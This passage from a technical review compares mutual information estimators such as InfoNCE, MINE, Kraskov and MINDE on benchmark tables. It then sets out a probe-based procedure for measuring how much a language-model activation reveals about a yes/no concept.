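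I(X;Y) = ½ ∫ E‖s(X_t | Y) − s(X_t)‖² dt

Here X_t is X with noise of amount t added, s is the score, and E is the average over examples. This estimate doesn't require comparing true pairs with shuffled ones, so batch size doesn't cap it.

Foresti and colleagues tested the methods on vectors in which each pair of coordinates shares 2 nats. The table gives the average estimates in nats from 100,000 examples. For the last column, they used an invertible function to make each Gaussian coordinate uniformly distributed, so the true values are unchanged.

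| Coordinates in each vector | True value | InfoNCE | MINE | Kraskov | MINDE | MINDE, uniform data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 8 | 5.95 | 6.66 | 7.38 | 7.81 | 7.25 |
| 16 | 32 | 6.24 | 9.81 | 8.14 | 31.0 | 22.6 |
| 64 | 128 | 6.24 | 9.51 | 4.95 | 99.6 | 50.1 |

InfoNCE's estimate stops rising at 6.24 nats, the logarithm of its batch size of 512. The Kraskov estimate falls as the number of coordinates rises from 16 to 64, although the true value quadruples. Only MINDE tracks the true value, and its estimate at 64 coordinates halves when the same dependence appears in uniform data. Its estimate of 99.6 nats is far above McAllester and Stratos's ceiling for guaranteed lower bounds, which is 28 nats for a sample of this size, but the ceiling doesn't apply because MINDE's estimate is not a guaranteed lower bound. On another distribution with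 a true value of 128 nats, a second version of MINDE gave an estimate of 288 nats.

MINDE also needs a lot of data. These are the estimates for four Gaussian coordinates in each vector, where the true value is 8 nats:

| Examples | InfoNCE | MINE | Kraskov | MINDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.09 | 6.22 | 3.35 | 360 |
| 1,000 | 5.80 | 6.71 | 5.16 | 28.9 |
| 10,000 | 5.94 | 6.76 | 6.55 | 8.12 |
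| 100,000 | 5.95 | 6.66 | 7.38 | 7.81 |

MINE's estimate hardly changes between a thousand examples and a hundred thousand, but it is more than a nat too low throughout. So an estimate that stops changing as the sample grows isn't necessarily close to the true value.

Foresti and colleagues conclude that no estimator is best in every case, and they name four barriers that any method faces. One is that the number of examples required grows exponentially with the mutual information. If Y records which of n equal intervals X falls into, the true value is ln n, and a sample of fewer than n examples can't include every value of Y. Another is numerical instability, as in the earlier example of a correlation of 0.999999. A third is that mutual information is the average of a log ratio that can vary greatly between examples, so the estimate is noisy even with a perfect critic.

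The last barrier is sensitivity to noise. Two standard Gaussian variables with a correlation of 1 − 10⁻⁹ share 10.0 nats. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each reduces this to 4.3 nats. MINDE uses diffusion models, which never train on completely clean data, so it tends to miss information that a little noise would destroy.

These barriers mainly affect large values, and a yes/no label can share at most 0.69 nats with the activations. Tests on images show that estimation can be difficult even for labels. Foresti and colleagues paired images by class, as Lee and Rhee had, using ten classes and true values of up to 2.3 nats. On raw MNIST images with a true value of 2.3 nats, MINE was off by 0.40 nats, MINDE by 0.51 and NWJ by 1.36. On the raw colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the critic-based methods failed completely.

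They then used a trained ResNet to compress each photograph to 16 numbers. At the same true value, MINE was off by only 0.01 nats, MINDE by 0.12, and the Kraskov estimator by less than 0.01. Such small errors suggest that the compressed photographs already fell into ten clean groups, which made the estimators' task easy. Another nearest-neighbour method, WKL, returned zero whatever the true value. With 512 numbers for each photograph, the critic-based methods still did well, but MINDE became numerically unstable and the Kraskov estimator did not finish in the time allowed.

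Compression can't add information about the class, so the raw photographs contained at least as much as the 16 numbers. Foresti and colleagues sensibly recommend compressing data before estimating, even for neural methods. But the estimate then depends on which information the compressing network made easy to extract.

### Assuming a simple form of dependence

Another way to get better estimates is to assume something about how the two variables are related. In *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas*, Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025) first train one network to turn X into uniform random numbers with an invertible function, and another to do the same for Y. This removes everything peculiar to X or Y alone and leaves only the dependence between them, which statisticians call a copula. Because the functions are invertible, the mutual information doesn't change. They then fit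 the copula with a mixture of up to 32 Gaussian-shaped components, and choose the number using held-out data.

They compared this method with four others on embeddings of film reviews from a Llama-3 model and from BERT. There were 4,000 pairs, and an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input from a short code, first reduced each embedding to 16 numbers. Nobody can derive the true values here, so Chen and colleagues computed reference values numerically. The table shows each estimate as a percentage of the reference value:

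| Method | Llama-3, reference 2.1 | Llama-3, reference 0.9 | BERT, reference 1.5 | BERT, reference 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | 87% | 79% | 95% | 90% |
| InfoNCE | 78% | 78% | 94% | 95% |
| MRE, a classifier with extra reference data | 82% | 137% | 82% | 155% |
| MIENF, which assumes a single Gaussian copula | 43% | 48% | 49% | 55% |
| Vector copula mixture | 96% | 92% | 81% | 95% |

The methods disagree by a factor of two or three on the same embeddings. Someone who measured the first Llama-3 dataset with MIENF and the second with MRE would get 0.91 and 1.23 and rank them in the wrong order. Repeating the runs wouldn't reveal the problem, because eight runs of the same method differed by less than 0.1 on average, far less than the differences between methods. Error bars that come only from repeated training are therefore weak evidence of accuracy.

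In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) assume instead that a few hidden numbers account for all the dependence between X and Y, however many coordinates each has. In their main test, X and Y each started as ten Gaussian numbers, with 4 bits of mutual information between them. A fixed random network then expanded each set of ten to 500 coordinates. With 256 examples, about half the number of coordinates, the InfoNCE estimate was close to 4 bits.

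This worked because each of the ten hidden pairs carried 0.4 bits, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.65, which is easy to detect. When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 4 bits over 100 hidden pairs, the correlations dropped to 0.23, and they recovered only part of the information even with about 100,000 examples. With 500 hidden pairs and correlations of 0.11, they couldn't get a reliable estimate. So the number of hidden dimensions mattered far more than the number of visible ones.

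Their procedure includes checks that most neural estimators lack. The critic compresses X and Y to k numbers each, and the user increases k until the estimate stops rising. Training stops when the estimate on held-out pairs peaks. The user then divides the data into 2, 3, and so on up to 10 equal parts, repeats the estimate on each part, and plots the average against the number of parts. If the points lie on a straight line, extending it to zero parts predicts the estimate for unlimited data, with an interval around it. If they don't, the user reports that the estimation failed.

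From 16,384 pairs of distorted MNIST digits that shared only their label, the procedure gave an estimate of 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, where the true value was 3.32. On a spiral task from the benchmark by Czyż and colleagues, with 25-dimensional vectors and a true value of 1.47 bits, it gave 1.40 ± 0.35, while InfoNCE alone gave about 1.0.

These checks can detect an estimate that is still changing, but not a critic that has missed the information entirely. If the label is the product of 4,096 signs, a critic will probably detect no information at any feasible sample size, and the points would lie on a straight line at zero. MINE's steady underestimates in the experiment by Foresti and colleagues are a milder case. The stopping rule also has a drawback, because the reported number is the estimate on the *training* pairs when the rule is applied. This may be more accurate, but it isn't a lower bound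 in the way that held-out loss is.

For photographs, the estimate depends heavily on the network that feeds the critic. Abdelaleem and colleagues used noisy pairs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and so at most 6.6 bits of label information. With a frozen, pretrained ResNet-20, the estimate soon levelled off well below 6.6 bits. When they trained everything from scratch, it was still rising at around 100,000 examples. They regard the frozen network's plateau as a ceiling and attribute the shortfall to classes that resemble each other. By the data-processing inequality, however, the photographs carry at least as much information as the frozen network's output, and a better network might extract more.

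Gowri and colleagues had also relied on low-dimensional structure in 2024. Their method compresses the variables, then estimates mutual information from the compressed versions. Abdelaleem and colleagues object that compressing X and Y separately can discard the information they share.

### A procedure for one yes/no concept

None of the benchmarks gives a good reason to prefer a general estimator to a probe when the label is yes or no. A probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the critic in MINE has to learn the same relation between activation and label. The following procedure estimates how much an activation with 4,096 coordinates reveals about a yes-or-no concept.

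1. Define the population of inputs and measure the label's entropy. Split the examples into training, validation and test sets, and keep near-duplicates, such as statements made from the same template, in the same set.

2. Train several families of probe: a linear one with a penalty on large weights, networks with one and two hidden layers, and perhaps a nearest-neighbour classifier on a compressed activation. Choose all settings on the validation set, and rescale the probabilities there to correct overconfidence.

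3. Calculate the label entropy minus the cross-entropy on the test set, once for each family. With 2,000 independent test examples, and losses that vary with a standard deviation of 1 bit, the standard error is 0.02 bits.

4. Repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels, and again with simple baselines, such as the length of the text or the identity of the word, in place of the activation. An untrained network with the same architecture shows how much of the readability is due to training.

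5. Train on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the training set, and plot the estimates. A curve that is still rising means that more data would probably raise the bound. A flat curve means only that more data of this kind may not help this family of probes.

6. Run the same probes on invented labels with a known answer.

In the last step, the researcher builds a benchmark from their own activations. They choose a random direction and label each activation "yes" if its component in that direction is above the median. The activation determines this label completely, so the mutual information is exactly 1 bit. Flipping 11% of the labels at random, as Lee and Rhee did with their image pairs, lowers it to half a bit. For a harder test, the researcher chooses two random directions and labels an activation "yes" when it is above the median in both or in neither. This is the two-sign example,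 so only the probes with hidden layers should recover much of the information.

Even the easy version can need a surprising amount of data. Suppose that the 4,096 coordinates are independent Gaussian numbers of equal size, and that the probe simply projects each activation onto the difference between the two class averages. The table gives its expected results on new examples:

| Training examples | Accuracy | Bits in the probe's yes/no answers | True value |
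|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 66% | 0.08 | 1 |
| 20,000 | 84% | 0.36 | 1 |
| 200,000 | 94% | 0.69 | 1 |

Real activations usually vary mainly in fewer directions, which makes the problem easier. But if a probe with 2,000 examples recovers only 0.08 bits of an invented 1-bit label, a similar score on a real concept is no evidence that the activation contains little information about that concept.

The report should give the label's entropy, the number of examples, and the estimate and accuracy for every family of probe, with confidence intervals that account for related examples. It should also include the learning curves and the results on shuffled and invented labels. Suppose the label is balanced, the linear probe extracts 0.40 bits and a probe with a hidden layer extracts 0.62. The researcher can then say that the activation carries at least about 0.62 bits, of which the linear probe extracted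 0.40 with this much training data. The only upper limit is the label's entropy of 1 bit. If every probe scores zero, the report should say that these probes found nothing with this many examples, and give how much of the invented labels they did find.
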